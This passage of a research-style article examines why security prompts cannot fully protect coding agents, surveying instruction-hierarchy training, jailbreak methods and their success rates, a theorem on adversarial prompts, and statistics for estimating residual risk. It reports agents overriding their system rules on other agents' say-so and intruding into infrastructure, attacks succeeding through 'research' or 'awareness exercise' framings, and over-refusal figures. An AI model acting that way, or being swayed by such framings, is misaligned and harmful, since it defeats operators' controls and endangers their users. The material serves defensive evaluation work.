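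The case for strict rules is strongest when the agent can do something the attacker could not easily get elsewhere. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a model that can work without a person guiding each step. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen protections against cyber misuse. A more capable agent can increase both $H$, because one successful request may achieve more, and $u$, because weaker models are poorer substitutes.

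How strict a company's internal assistant should be may depend on whether it is asked to write a program or run it. An employee who only wants the code for a backup utility can probably get it from another model, so a refusal may prevent little harm. But if the agent has access to every computer in the department, it can run the program where an outside model can't. It is therefore reasonable for the assistant to be fairly permissive about writing common dual-use programs and much stricter about running them on other people's machines.

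Better training can reduce the conflict between the two aims. *PurpCode* reports that its method made a model safer on cybersecurity requests while reducing over-refusal. Operators who can't train the model can instead apply different rules to different users. Hyrax (2026) notes that OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme reserves some capabilities for vetted security professionals. A company could give its IT team a separate agent that accepts requests for department-wide backups, while the general assistant refuses them. The employee in the running example would then need to get hold of an administrator's account, which is harder than inventing a cover story.

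## Why a prompt cannot guarantee security

Every security prompt described so far let some attacks through, perhaps only because nobody has written a good enough prompt or because the models were too weak to follow it. To guarantee security, a prompt would have to make the agent withhold harmful help whatever the user wrote. Limited space and disguised requests already make that difficult. Researchers have proposed several other limits. Better training can reduce some of them, but others apply to any rule that judges one conversation at a time.

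### Rules and attacks in the same text

The operator's rules and the attacker's message reach the model in one text, so the model itself has to apply the rules. It does so only with some probability, which depends on everything else in the context.

The model learns in training to give the operator's text more weight. *When Context Gets Root* (2026), a study of the harness (the software around a model), explains that providers train this habit deliberately, and that ordinary training conversations reinforce it because models in them almost always follow the system prompt. As a result, if the harness mistakenly labels an attacker's text as privileged, the model will give that text more weight too.

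The ranking can fail in practice, as a recent incident shows. Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) recount in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* that OpenAI agents undergoing tests broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Some of the agents had taken messages from other agents as permission to override the security rules in their system messages.

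An operator might try to fix this by stating in the prompt that its rules come first. According to *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), earlier tests found that this often helps little when instructions conflict.

### Training models to rank instructions

A better reply is to train the ranking into the model. Researchers call the ranking an instruction hierarchy, and Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a study from OpenAI, define it precisely. They start with all possible responses and go through the roles in order: system, developer, user, tool. At each role $i$ they update the set of allowed responses:

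$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if } B_{i-1} \cap C_i \neq \varnothing \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $B_{i-1}$ contains the responses that the higher roles allow, and $C_i$ contains those that follow role $i$'s instructions. If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, no response satisfies both instructions, so the model should ignore the user's.

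*Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) trains models to reason about such conflicts. Another model rewrites half of the user prompts to contradict the system prompt, and the model in training is rewarded for resolving the contradiction correctly. These attacks stay the same throughout training, while the OpenAI team used attacks that adapt. The team chose rules simple enough for a short program to check, such as never using a certain word. An attacking model without safety training tries a message on the current version of the defending model, is told whether the defending model followed the rule, and revises the message before it becomes a training example.

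The team trained GPT-5-Mini in this way and compared it with the original.

| Measure | Original | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Rules kept, average of 16 benchmarks | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Rules kept in conversations where user and system instructions conflict | 84% | 95% |
| Unsafe behaviour, with a safety policy in the system prompt | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Human attackers' success per task | 36.2% | 11.7% |
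| Human attackers' success per attempt | 1.5% | 0.4% |

The tests with human attackers are the most informative, because the 127 paid testers could revise their messages after each failure and competed for a bounty, usually of $510. They averaged 33 attempts per task against the original model and 52 against the trained one, yet their success rate per task was two thirds lower against the trained model. It fell further, to 7.1%, when a second model checked each reply.

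But 11.7% is still far from a guarantee. When the team trained an attacking model specifically against the finished defender, its success rate kept climbing during training. The second model slowed this progress but did not stop it. Operators also can't easily make up the difference by adding more text. Most of the simple additions the team tested, such as restating the hierarchy in the system prompt, helped the original model but did little for the trained one and sometimes made it worse.

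Chen and colleagues found that existing collections of training examples contain conflicts over how to do a task, but none in which the operator and the user each set a different task. They built 9,544 examples of this kind. In one, the operator tells the model to put tags around the user's message, while the user tells it to swap upper and lower case in the operator's system message. The researchers measured "conflict resistance", which is a model's performance under conflict divided by its performance without one. Training on these examples raised it by 34.3 percentage points for one small model and 19.4 for another. The gains carried over to realistic tasks quite unlike the training examples, but the researchers did not test adaptive attackers.

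*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 current model configurations and found that overall compliance varied widely, from 32.9% to 97.8%. When a single user message conflicted with the system prompt, the models followed the system prompt 84.6% of the time on average. They did worst on rules about which tools they may call, which is a concern for coding agents because they do direct harm through tool calls.

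A model that ranked its instructions perfectly might still write the employee's program, because it has to notice a conflict before it can resolve one. A request for a backup utility does not appear to conflict with a rule against stealing passwords, so by the definition above, the model should satisfy both.

### Do rules fade as a conversation grows?

A second proposed limit is instruction drift, in which a model follows an instruction less and less as the conversation continues. One possible cause is that the security prompt makes up an ever smaller share of the text.

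*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) reports that, in trial runs of 30 turns, a model assigned to attack another model began to abandon its harmful goal after about 15. It picked up the target's polite tone and ended up thanking the target for its "thoughtful insights". The attacking model had been trained only on single-message attacks, which may have made it unusually prone to drift. If it can stop following its instructions in this way, a coding agent might also stop following its operator's.

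Rawal, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation*, tested whether models write less secure code over several turns when nobody is attacking. Their benchmark, MT-Sec, converts 792 programming tasks into conversations with three messages from an honest developer. The developer adds features step by step in one version, changes their mind in another, and asks the model to reorganise the code in a third. The finished program must pass the same functional and security tests as a program written in a single turn.

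When the developer added features step by step, the share of programs that were both correct and secure fell from 51.9% to 30.8% for Claude Opus 4 and from 50.1% to 29.0% for GPT-5 in the Codex harness. Most of this drop came from programs that no longer worked. For Claude Opus 4, the share of programs that worked but were insecure rose only from 12.7% to 14.7%. But as a share of working programs, insecure ones rose from about one in five to one in three, so security seems to have suffered as well.

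Length alone does not explain the drop, which seems to come from the difficulty of keeping track of related, changing requirements. Rawal and colleagues replaced the first two messages with unrelated tasks, which made the prompts longer but removed the need to build on earlier work. OpenAI's o4-mini then scored 58%, about the same as with a single message (56.8%), but only 38.7% when it had to extend its own code. However, these prompts averaged only about 570 tokens, so the result is weak evidence about coding sessions that fill most of the context window.

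The researchers also added a short security policy for each task and varied where it appeared. The table shows the share of correct and secure programs when the developer added features step by step.

| Model | No policy | In the system prompt | In the last message | In every message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 30.6% | 32.4% | 35.5% | 32.3% |
| o3 | 31.0% | 33.0% | 34.8% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4o | 26.7% | 28.9% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
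| DeepSeek-V3 | 26.0% | 24.1% | 25.5% | 28.5% |

The policy worked better in the last message than in the system prompt for all four models. Each difference could be due to chance, but the pattern is consistent with distant instructions carrying less weight. Repeating the policy in every message was often worse than stating it once at the end, because some models revised security code that was already correct. An operator who wants to place a reminder next to the newest message should test it first. The policy never restored a model's performance to the level it reached with a single message and no policy.

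MT-Sec measures accidental flaws, so it is only indirect evidence about whether models refuse attackers. No model refused a task given in a single message, but Claude Sonnet 4 refused 2.7% of the tasks given over a conversation, even though the requests were legitimate. A growing conversation can evidently make a model more likely to refuse, as well as less likely.

ADVERSA's main experiment also gives little support to the idea that a model's resistance erodes gradually. The attacking model pursued five harmful goals against Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, with up to ten rounds per conversation. It succeeded in 4 of the 15 conversations, three times in the first round and once in the second. Both successes against Claude Opus 4.6 came in the first round, where the attacker presented one request as academic research and the other as a test of a network's capacity. GPT-5.2 refused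 an openly harmful request, then complied when the attacker called it a security awareness exercise. In the other conversations, the models' refusals became firmer in later rounds.

These results suggest that framing matters more than persistence, but the study is very small. With 4 successes in 15 conversations, the true success rate could be from about 8% to 55%. Conversations ended as soon as an attack succeeded, so the later rounds include only goals that had already failed. The attacker also tended to forget its goal, so the study did not test sustained pressure well.

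The high multi-turn failure rate in the Google study could therefore have come from rules losing their effect as the conversation grew, from extra chances to find a framing that worked, or from requests that were harmful only in combination. An evaluator can partly separate these causes by replaying the last message of each successful attack in a new conversation, with the same files in the workspace. If the attack still works, the earlier conversation was not needed to weaken the rules' effect on the agent.

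### Harmless parts of a harmful program

A user can also ask for a harmful program in pieces, in separate conversations. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argue that no check on individual outputs can prevent this. They describe such a check as a function that passes a text if it belongs to a set $P$ of permitted texts and otherwise replaces it with a refusal. A harmful program $w$ may then consist of permitted parts:

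$$w = S(e_1, \dots, e_n), \qquad e_i \in P, \quad w \notin P$$

The structure $S$ describes how the parts fit together. For the password copier, one part might copy a folder and another might connect to other computers. The user requests each part in a new conversation and assembles the parts afterwards, so neither $S$ nor the finished program ever reaches the check.

Even a check that made no mistakes would pass every part, because every part is permitted. The operator could stop $w$ only by banning at least one of the parts, and honest users need those parts too. A security prompt has the same weakness, because the agent cannot see the other conversations.

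Glukhov and colleagues argue that even if a system can give only two permitted answers, a user could in theory treat them as 0 and 1 and extract a forbidden text one bit at a time. The model would have to follow the encoding instructions accurately, and in 2023 the researchers thought GPT-4 would struggle to do so.

They also apply Rice's theorem to recognising malicious code. Under this theorem, no procedure can correctly decide for every possible program whether its behaviour falls into a given category. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, whose memory is finite, and it allows for a cautious check that refuses whenever it is unsure. It rules out only a check that is always right, but in practice even much weaker goals, such as reliable virus detection, have proved difficult.

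The splitting argument has limits too, some of which Glukhov and colleagues point out. An attacker has to know which parts to request and how to combine them. Someone who asked a model for single letters could assemble any text, but only by already knowing it, so the model would have contributed nothing. How much splitting helps an attacker therefore depends on how much skill the assembly takes. The skill required may be falling, since another model can do some of the work, as one did when Trajectory Labs tested Fable 5.1.

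Splitting also works less well if the attacker wants the agent to run the program on the company's own machines, because the parts then have to come together where the company can see them. An operator could also look for patterns across a user's conversations, although a prompt cannot do this. Glukhov and colleagues did not analyse such combined checks in detail, but they expect splitting to work against them too. An attacker can spread the requests over several accounts or several companies' models so that no single operator has the full record.

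### Protection that depends on the attack

A prompt that stops one kind of attack may do little against another. *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 defences against nine published attack methods, using 50 harmful requests and a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. Two of the defences consist only of prompt text. One, ICD, adds examples of a model responding safely, and the other reminds the model to be responsible. The table shows the attack success rate per request for six of the methods.

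| Attack | General approach | No defence | Examples (ICD) | Reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | Evolves readable prompts by trial and selection | 76% | 66% | 20% |
| CodeChameleon | Presents the request as code | 62% | 46% | 18% |
| TAP | Tries many rewordings and drops weak ones | 40% | 24% | 6% |
| Cipher | Encodes the request | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| ICA | Adds examples of a model complying | 2% | 0% | 0% |
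| GCG | Adds a computed string of characters | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all nine | | 34% | 20% | 6% |

With ICD, attack success rates ranged from 0% to 66%. ICD's effect varied a little less than this range suggests, because two of the three attacks that it reduced to 0% had hardly worked without it. It made a large difference only against Cipher. Against AutoDAN, it stopped only 5 more requests out of 50, which could be chance.

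The average success rate understates the risk because attackers can choose their method. Someone who tried all nine methods against ICD would succeed on at least 66% of the requests, compared with an average of 20%. Against the reminder, they would succeed on at least 20%, compared with an average of 6%.

An operator can test prompts against many kinds of attack and choose the one with the best worst-case result, which here would be the reminder. But the reminder also raised Llama's refusals of 250 harmless prompts from 8.0% to 22.0%, whereas ICD left them almost unchanged at 7.2%. With a second model, Qwen3.5-4B, the reminder led to fewer refusals (4.8%) than ICD (7.6%). The only defence that stopped all nine attacks completely was a filter called Prompt Guard, and in the configuration that did so, it also rejected every harmless prompt.

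Both models are small, and larger ones may follow a prompt more consistently. But Wu and colleagues found a similar weakness in larger models, where a persona template more than doubled attack success against their most specific prompts.

Protection can also vary within a single run. Mia and colleagues tested an attack called TRACE, which breaks a harmful task into steps, on an agent with planning, memory and tools. The share of unsafe plans rose from 26% to 91%, although only 12% of the final answers were harmful. A defence called Self-Eval cut harmful answers to zero, but 94% of the plans were still unsafe. This matters for coding agents because a safe final message does not undo a harmful command that has already run.

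### A theorem about harmful prompts

The limits described so far rest on experiments or on attackers who use several conversations. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) gives a mathematical proof that, under certain assumptions, there is always a prompt that will bring out a behaviour that training has made rare but not removed.

They give every sentence a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for some behaviour, such as politeness. They then write the model's probability distribution over text as a mixture of two parts:

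$$\mathbb{P} = \alpha\,\mathbb{P}_- + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{P}_+$$

The badly behaved part $\mathbb{P}_-$ starts with weight $\alpha$, which may be tiny but must be greater than zero. The theorem also assumes that the average score of $\mathbb{P}_-$ stays at or below some negative number $\gamma$, whatever the prompt. Finally, the two parts must remain distinguishable, meaning that for each new sentence in text drawn from $\mathbb{P}_-$, the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under $\mathbb{P}_-$ to its probability under $\mathbb{P}_+$ must on average exceed $\beta$.

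Under these assumptions, for any small $\epsilon > 0$ there is a prompt of length

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

after which the expected score of the model's next sentence is below $\gamma + \epsilon$. The length is in sentences, not tokens.

The proof works because a prompt changes the weights of the two parts. After a prompt $s$, their ratio is

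$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{P}_-(s)}{\mathbb{P}_+(s)}$$

If the prompt consists of text that $\mathbb{P}_-$ would typically produce, each sentence multiplies this ratio by a factor of roughly $e^{\beta}$ or more, so the prompt soon overcomes even a very small $\alpha$. Suppose $\log(1/\alpha) = 20$, so that $\alpha$ is about 2 in a billion, and $\beta = 10$. Both values lie within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Meta's Llama models. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives 2.4, so three sentences are enough. Training that made the behaviour another thousand times rarer would add only 0.7 of a sentence.

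### What the theorem implies for protective prompts

Wolf and colleagues prove a second theorem for models with a fixed protective prompt $s_0$. Some harmful prompt still exists with probability at least $1-\delta$, but the length that guarantees success grows by

$$\frac{\beta'}{\beta}|s_0| + \frac{\sigma}{\beta}\sqrt{\frac{|s_0|}{\delta}} + 1$$

Here $|s_0|$ is the number of sentences in the protective prompt, $\beta'$ is an upper limit on how strongly a typical sentence from $\mathbb{P}_+$ favours $\mathbb{P}_+$, and $\sigma$ limits how much this evidence varies. The theorem also requires that $\mathbb{P}_-$ is always the more likely source of a bad sentence, and that the two parts stay distinguishable after any text that ends with a bad sentence.

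With the researchers' estimates for Llama 2 ($\beta'/\beta = 1.5$ and $\sigma/\beta = 0.35$), a protective prompt of ten sentences would add 19.5 sentences to the attack length in the theorem if $\delta = 0.1$. That length is sufficient for an attack, but shorter attacks may exist, as Wolf and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix. Their statement elsewhere that the harmful prompt must grow in proportion to the protective one therefore goes further than the theorem. The theorem proves an upper limit on this kind of protection but no minimum, so an operator who writes a longer prompt is not guaranteed more security.

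The result for conversations is more encouraging because the attacker needs additional text to outweigh the model's own replies. The early replies usually come from the model's well-behaved part, and each one strengthens that part when it enters the context. This fits the firmer refusals in the later rounds of ADVERSA, but the theorem still guarantees that an attack exists.

Wolf and colleagues tested the mechanism on Llama 2 13B chat, a 2023 model. They could not extract $\mathbb{P}_-$ from the model itself, so they trained a copy to behave badly and used the text it generated as the harmful prompt. The original model's behaviour changed after about three sentences, close to what the theory predicted. The default protective prompt delayed the change by only about one sentence.

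### Why the theorem does not predict failure rates

An existence proof shows that a working prompt exists, not how often real attackers find one. A deployed agent's failure rate depends on who attacks it, what they know and how long they keep trying, and the formula includes none of these. The theorem could hold for both a model that fails in 2.60% of attacks and one that fails in 46.88%.

The quantities that do appear are hard to measure for a coding agent. Nobody can isolate the part of a commercial model that would help steal passwords, so its $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are unknown. The estimates for Llama come from attitudes such as agreeableness and opposition to immigration, and there is no reason to expect the same values for writing malware.

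The theorem also counts a model as failing when its next sentence is bad on average, which is a much weaker condition than causing real harm. An agent that steals passwords has to choose the right files, write working code and complete a series of tool calls. It could agree to help in one sentence, then refuse or make a mistake in the next. A dual-use request, such as one for a backup utility, also has no fixed score for how bad it is.

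The proof also relies on harmful prompts made of text typical of the badly behaved part of the model, which a separate filter might easily recognise. Disguised requests are the biggest problem for coding agents, and they don't have to bring out that part, because an agent can write the employee's backup utility while behaving exactly as it was trained to.

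## Estimating the risk that remains

A test measures an agent's failure rate in a few chosen scenarios, with one kind of attacker and one grader. Before using that rate to judge whether the agent is safe enough, an operator has to allow for chance, persistent attackers, grading mistakes and differences between the test and real use.

### Sampling error

In the Google study, the protected coding assistant failed in 15 of 32 conversations. Another 32 scenarios of the same kind would probably have given a different number. A 95% confidence interval shows how much the result could vary by chance. If the test were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.

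The most familiar method adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, showed by simulation that this makes the range too narrow in small tests. With 100 questions, its supposed 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. An agent that never fails even gets an interval of zero width, as if its safety were certain. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also recommends Wilson for a single rate from 15 to 100 test items. For an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ trials, its limits are

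$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. The table applies this to the Google results, taking the single-turn total as 154.

| Attacks | Security prompt | Failures | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn | No | 30 of 154 | 19.5% | 14% to 26% |
| Single-turn | Yes | 4 of 154 | 2.6% | 1.0% to 6.5% |
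| Multi-turn | No | 24 of 32 | 75.0% | 58% to 87% |
| Multi-turn | Yes | 15 of 32 | 46.9% | 31% to 64% |

The true multi-turn failure rate with the prompt could therefore plausibly be anywhere from a third to almost two thirds. The gap between single-turn and multi-turn attacks is far too large to be due to chance.

The two multi-turn intervals overlap slightly, but that doesn't mean the prompt had no effect. Arawjo warns that comparing error bars by eye doesn't answer this question. If both versions of the assistant faced the same 32 scenarios, a paired comparison is better, because Bowyer and colleagues point out that the difficulty of each scenario then largely cancels out. Let $b$ be the number of scenarios in which only the unprotected assistant failed, and $c$ the number in which only the protected one failed. Arawjo's simulations favour the Bonett–Price interval for the difference:

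$$d \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{n+2}\left(\frac{b+c+2}{n+2}-d^2\right)}, \qquad d=\frac{b-c}{n+2}$$

The published totals give only the difference between the number of failures the prompt prevented and the number it caused, $b - c = 9$. If it prevented nine and caused none, the interval for the reduction is 10 to 43 percentage points. If it prevented 17 and caused eight, which is also consistent with the totals, the interval is −2 to 55 points, which includes zero. A list of outcomes by scenario would show which case is closer to the truth, so an operator should always keep one.

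### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p$, all $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one success therefore follows the same formula as false alarms over a long task:

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 provides data for checking this formula. Anthropic tested its models with Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan that improves its attacks as it goes. The test covered indirect prompt injection in coding environments, so the results can be used to check the arithmetic but not to estimate the risk from direct attacks. The table shows results without additional safeguards, and its last column applies the formula to the one-attempt rate.

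| Model | Success at one attempt | Goals achieved within 200 attempts | Prediction for 200 independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, with or without extended thinking | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0% |
| Opus 4.5, extended thinking | 0.3% | 10.0% | 45% |
| Opus 4.5, standard | 0.7% | 17.5% | 75% |
| Sonnet 4.5, extended thinking | 18.3% | 70.0% | Almost 100% |
| Sonnet 4.5, standard | 31.6% | 87.5% | Almost 100% |

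The formula predicts far too many successes for Opus 4.5, even though an attacker that learns should do better than one making independent attempts. The likely reason is that some goals are much easier than others. Suppose that a tenth of the goals have a 3% chance of success per attempt and the rest have none. The average per attempt is then 0.3%, and almost exactly 10% of goals succeed within 200 attempts, as in the table. For $G$ goals with different chances $p_i$, the correct calculation is

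$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

This is never higher than the result of putting the average chance into the simple formula. An operator who has only an average rate can therefore use that result as a rough upper limit, provided the attacker doesn't improve between attempts.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found the same pattern in attacks on chat models with 159 harmful requests. For each request, the chance that every attempt had failed fell as quickly as the formula predicts. The average over all requests fell much more slowly, because a few requests had a very low chance of success on each attempt.

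Concentration is partly good news for a defender, who can look for the rule that is missing for the weak goals. But a goal with a tiny chance of success may look safe in a short test. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, try to predict success at $N$ attempts from a smaller number $n$:

$$\text{ASR}_N \approx 1-(1-\text{ASR}_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

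$\text{ASR}_n$ is the share of goals achieved within $n$ attempts, and $\alpha$ is smaller when more goals have a very low chance of success. If 20% of goals succeed within 100 attempts and $\alpha$ is 0.3, the formula predicts 60% within 1,000. In tests on chat models, predictions for 1,000 attempts based on 100 were off by less than 2 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler method. However, *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that success follows such a regular pattern, so it would be unwise to extrapolate much beyond the data.

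The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of attempts. In tests by Feng and colleagues against GPT-4.1-mini, one method did worse than another on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth. The ranking of two security prompts could reverse in the same way, so it is worth repeating the comparison with as many attempts as a determined employee might make.

The 0% for Opus 4.6 is an excellent result, but it has limits. All the 200-attempt rates in the table are multiples of 2.5%, which would fit a test with 40 goals. If so, the Wilson interval for zero successes reaches almost 9% of goals. The result also depends on the attacker. When Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen without extended thinking, the original version of Shade achieved 7.14% of its goals within 200 attempts, and a stronger version achieved 85.7% against the same model.

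### Units of counting

In Anthropic's browser tests, the attack success rate was much higher when counted by scenario than by attempt. An attacker made ten attempts in each of 389 scenarios. Against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking, 6.40% of attempts succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 18.77% of scenarios. For Opus 4.6, the figures were 0.29% and 2.06%. Comparing the per-attempt rate for Opus 4.5 with the per-scenario rate for Opus 4.6 would suggest a threefold improvement, but the per-scenario rate fell ninefold.

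Published comparisons sometimes mix units. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined a claim that one attack was better than another because it succeeded on 89% of goals rather than 31%. The first attack had 392 chances per goal and the second had one. They also sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each with highly random output, and 83% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply. In an earlier comparison, most of the specially designed attacks had scored below 60% on that model. The graders differed, so the numbers are not exactly comparable, but repeating an unmodified request is evidently a serious attack.

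The word "attempt" can mislead readers about how many prompts were tried. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) reports that an automated search succeeded in 8.75% of attempts against Claude Fable 5.1 in chat. Each attempt was a whole search against one goal, in which the attacker could try many versions of a prompt. For a coding agent, it is usually most useful to count one attacker pursuing one goal as one attempt, and to report how many messages and restarts the test allowed.

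### The resilience gap

Some benchmarks report how much an attack raises the failure rate, which is easy to confuse with the failure rate itself. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on 264 harmful or sensitive requests, first in plain form and then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. Unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, so the "resilience gap", which is the drop in the share of safe replies, was 7.57 percentage points. The benchmark covers only single messages to chat models, not multi-turn attacks or agents.

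The failure rate under attack can be high even when it is only slightly above the rate without an attack. Under attack, unsafe replies to requests about violent crime rose from 1.56% to 16.67%, a gap of about 15 points. For suicide and self-harm, they rose from 14.06% to 16.05%, a gap of only 2 points. The rates under attack were almost equal, but the gaps differed because the models were much safer on violent crime to begin with. Three models had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe replies under attack, perhaps because they recognised the jailbreak or didn't understand the rewritten request.

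The gap measures how much a disguise weakens an agent's refusals, but an operator needs the failure rate under attack to estimate risk.

### Errors by automated judges

Most large tests use a language model as the judge of whether an attack succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected effect of its errors:

$$\text{reported rate} = t\,r + f\,(1-r)$$

Here $r$ is the true success rate, $t$ is the share of successful attacks that the judge counts as successes, and $f$ is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes. Suppose $t = 90\%$ and $f = 5\%$. If half of all attacks succeed, the measured rate is 47.5%, close to the true rate. If only 1% succeed, the measured rate is 5.9%, and most of the reported successes are false. False alarms matter more as the defence improves, so when a test has few reported successes, a person should check them all.

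The same judge can also make different errors on different agents. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the measured failure rates are 60% and 46% because the judge makes different kinds of error on each system. A security prompt could cause this problem if it changes how the agent words its answers, so an evaluator should measure the judge's errors separately with and without the prompt.

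Current judges still disagree widely. Franco had five recent models review 6,840 attacks on chat models, nearly all of which an earlier automated check had flagged as successful. GPT-6 Astra Pro labelled 66.5% of them harmful, compared with 20.0% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Franco counted an attack as successful only if at least four of the five judges agreed. This rule confirmed between 15.5% and 93.8% of the flagged successes, depending on the target model and the type of attack.

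If $t$ and $f$ are known, one can solve the equation for the true rate, but error rates from one set of responses may not apply to another. In a calibration set for the MLCommons benchmark, the judges missed 16.4% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. At those rates, they would flag 37.9% of responses even if all were safe. They flagged only 18.65% under attack, so solving the equation gives a true rate below zero. The calibration responses came from only 15 requests and were probably harder to judge than the rest. Maple and colleagues advise against treating the absolute rates as precise.

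A safer correction uses a random sample from the test itself. Arawjo recommends a method called prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form, it takes the judge's average over all $N$ conversations and adds the average difference between human and judge on a random sample of $m$:

$$\hat r=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}J_i+\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(H_j-J_j)$$

$J$ and $H$ are the judge's and the human's verdicts, each 1 for a successful attack and 0 otherwise. Suppose the judge labels 80 of 400 conversations as successful attacks, or 20%. In a random sample of 50 of them, it labels ten as successes and a person labels six. The correction is −8 percentage points, which gives an estimate of 12%. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human labels, and the estimate needs a confidence interval that reflects the small sample. The correction is still needed when the judge and human agree closely,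 because in Arawjo's simulations of yes-or-no scores, better agreement made false findings rarer but did not eliminate them.

### From test scenarios to real use

Even with perfect grading, a test measures only the scenarios it includes. Evaluators usually choose scenarios for being informative rather than typical. For MLCommons, Maple and colleagues looked for requests that most of twelve models had handled safely but at least two had not. Selecting requests this way makes weaknesses easier to find, but the resulting set doesn't represent what users typically ask.

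Some test requests are not harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten supposedly prohibited requests about political activity from a well-known comparison of jailbreaks. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, would clearly be acceptable in two, and would be borderline in seven. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

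The mix of attacks can matter more than any of these problems. If $w_g$ is the share of real attacks that are of type $g$, and $r_g$ is the failure rate for that type, the overall rate is

$$r=\sum_g w_g\,r_g$$

With the Google study's rates for the protected assistant, the overall failure rate is 7% if 90% of real attacks are single messages and the rest are conversations. If half are single messages, it is 25%. The defence can also change the mix, since an employee whose first message fails may continue the attack as a conversation.

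Real attackers may be weaker than those in a test. Anthropic expects lower success rates in practice than in its computer-use test, where a strong attacker faced simplified scenarios and the agent could always find the injected text. An operator can look for evidence of real attacks in its own logs by reviewing a random sample of conversations as well as those a monitor flagged, because the flagged ones alone would leave out attacks whose disguise fooled the monitor.

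### A worked estimate

Consider the company whose employee wants the "backup utility" that steals saved passwords. A simple estimate of the expected yearly loss is

$$R = A \times s \times (1-q) \times L$$

$A$ is the number of times a year that an employee tries to manipulate the agent into such a theft, counting all messages towards one goal as one attempt. The agent writes the harmful program in a share $s$ of these attempts, other protections stop a share $q$ of those programs before they do harm, and each completed theft costs $L$.

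All the inputs below are invented. The middle value for $s$ is close to the Google study's multi-turn rate, but this company's assistant could do much better or worse. With the middle values, the company can expect 1.8 completed thefts and a loss of $180,000 a year. The last column shows the effect of changing one input at a time while keeping the others at their middle values.

| Input (invented) | Favourable | Middle | Unfavourable | Expected yearly loss |
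|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation attempts per year | 5 | 20 | 60 | $45,000 to $540,000 |
| Success rate per attempt | 30% | 45% | 65% | $120,000 to $260,000 |
| Share stopped later | 95% | 80% | 50% | $45,000 to $450,000 |
| Loss per completed theft | $10,000 | $100,000 | $2 million | $18,000 to $3.6 million |

Severity adds the most uncertainty to the estimate in this example, because a stolen password may open a test account or the company's payroll system. The success rate, the only input that the tests in the previous sections measure, adds the least. Doubling either would double the estimated loss, but the company already knows the success rate to within a factor of about two. Finding out which passwords the agent can reach would therefore improve the estimate more than running more test conversations. The opposite would be true for a company with a good record of past losses but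 no test results.

The loss is proportional to the share of attacks that later checks miss, so raising the share they stop, $q$, from 80% to 90% halves the loss, as does raising it from 90% to 95%. This share is easy to overestimate, because a disguise that gets an attack past the agent may also get it past a monitor. The company should therefore measure $q$ on attacks that got past the agent rather than on attacks in general.

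The same calculation gives the value of the security prompt. If the agent would fail in 75% of attempts without it, the expected loss would be $300,000 a year. The prompt therefore saves $120,000 a year, which is a very good return on a few hundred words of text, but 60% of the loss remains.

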